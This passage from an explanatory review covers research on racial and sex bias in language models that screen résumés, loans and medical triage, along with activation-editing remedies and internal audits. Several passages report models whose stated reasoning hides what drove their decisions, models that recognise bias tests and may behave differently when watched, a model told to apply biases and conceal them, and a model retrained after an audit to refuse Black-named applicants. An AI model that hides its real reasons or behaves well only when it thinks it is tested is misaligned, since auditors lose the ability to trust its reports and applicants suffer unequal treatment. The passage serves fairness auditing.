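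Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this comparison. Their program uses a language model to suggest factors that might affect the decision, such as a candidate's religion or tone. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in that factor and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. It reports a factor if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

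On the résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, the program found biases in the same direction, but of only 3 to 5 points. On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher when the application mentioned a minority religion. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that this changed. In one example, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version of the application, but decided that creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Two Gemma models favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, which few auditors would have thought to test.

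To test the program, the researchers told a model to apply certain biases and hide them, and the program found 85% of these. Its weak point is deciding what counts as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up demographics, once adding that they were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counts such mentions as openness, although a model can write that race is irrelevant and still approve fewer people of one race.

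### Why audits of these models disagree

Bowen and colleagues found a bias against Black applicants, while the hiring tests showed a bias in their favour. Gao and colleagues think the difference may come from changes in training. They ran 24,024 pairs of invented candidates through each of 14 models. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every model from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. A gap in either direction means the model treats equally qualified people differently because of race. Only one of the models was from 2023, though, so the evidence for a difference between generations is limited.

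The age of the models cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have reached three different verdicts on a single one, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, hiring | The candidate's name | Favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann, mortgages | The applicant's name | No significant difference |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mortgages | The neighbourhood | Refused minority-area versions 12.0 points more often |

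Measured bias depends on the task, how race is signaled, and which output is examined. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the size and even the direction of the measured bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries from matched résumés, and every model gave men the higher average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The models' written recommendations also described women as warmer and men as more assertive, but most of this difference came from warm and assertive wording that the researchers had put into the résumés.

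Current models may have improved. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For interview decisions, the estimated gap was 0.2 points, and the interval around it ruled out a gap close to the 12 points found in the earlier hiring tests.

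But their prompts were short, like the bare prompts on which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. The models also described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when the researchers put one profile under four different names side by side and asked what the request was for. They ranked the four candidates equally in every case. A lender could not assume that the same model would be as even-handed with a real file that does not look like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran partly addressed this by hiding the comparison among profiles of different quality, and again found no significant gap.

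### Removing race and sex from the model's calculations

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that changes the model's internal computation, so it does not depend on the model following an instruction. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in this space of numbers, and that moving along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. The method finds the directions for race and sex and removes differences in the activations along them.

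1. The researchers ran the model on invented prompts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. Scaling the result to length 1 gave a direction u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
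4. Whenever the model later processed a résumé, they changed each activation v to v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose one group's activations average 6 along the direction and the other's average 2. Every résumé's activation is then moved to the midpoint, 4, whether it started at 5 or at 1. The rest of the activation, at right angles to the direction, stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex, for every word and in every layer. Setting the value to zero instead had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, probably because zero was far from anything those models normally produce.

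After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the company details that had made the written instructions fail. The edit also reduced the models' preference for candidates who listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges, so this reduction suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges.

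| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Interview rate in realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attributed the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that explanation seems insufficient for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the model had started with gaps of 12 points for both race and sex, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add only about 12 points to the average, and the rate rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model less strict in some way unrelated to bias. The knowledge test cannot show whether the additional candidates deserved interviews, and the résumés came with no record of later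 job performance.

An instruction leaves the information about race in place and relies on the model to disregard it, which may work in one prompt and fail in another. The edit changes the model's calculation, whatever the prompt contains. However, it requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. A lender or employer that rents a commercial model would need the developer to make the edit. In earlier work cited by Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan's edit roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

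Removing the race direction would not fix a disparity like the small lender's. If a language model counted frequent moves equally against everyone, that penalty and the gap in approvals would remain.

### What an auditor can learn from the internals

A model's activations are part of the calculation that produces its decision, whereas its written reasons are another output. An auditor with access to the activations can test whether they contain information about race, and can alter that information to see whether the decision changes. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, each pair differing only in the applicant's name. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names, so it would have passed a test that compared only approval rates.

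The average difference in activations between the two versions grew from layer to layer but almost vanished in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations of White-named applicants whom the model had approved. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Pushing the activations of refused Black-named applicants towards the White average had little effect. In Qwen2.5, decisions about Black-named applicants were easier to reverse, and in Llama-3.1 the method did not reverse decisions reliably.

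Tripathy and Buckmann concluded that auditing outputs is not enough, because a model can retain a racial signal that could later affect its decisions. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the signal affects any decision in normal use. The researchers multiplied the difference between names from different racial groups by 40, and no real application would produce a difference that large. As a control, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But the differences between those names were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 produced a smaller change.

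They also searched for prompts that would bring the bias out. When the model was told to consider whether an applicant's name and region suggested social credibility, its approval rate fell to 10.0% for Black names, compared with 37.6% for White names. That instruction was close to a request for discrimination. When the model was told only to be cautious with unfamiliar-looking profiles, with no mention of names or places, the gap was much smaller, at 17.8% for Black names and 19.6% for White names.

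Finding a racial signal is easier than explaining it. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into separate, recognisable concepts, and found no component that corresponded to race. Karvonen and Marks had found such components in other models and saw hints that they were more common in the more biased models, but thought the evidence too weak for firm conclusions. An auditor who finds no race component therefore cannot certify that a model ignores race.

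Even a clear finding would apply only to the version that the auditor examined. Tripathy and Buckmann trained Gemma to refuse applicants with Black names by adding 5,888 adjustable numbers to a model with 12 billion. A lender could therefore change the model's behaviour after an audit for less than a dollar of computing time, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests after every update. The experiment does not prove that the original model had a hidden bias, since a model only needs to tell the names apart to learn such a rule.
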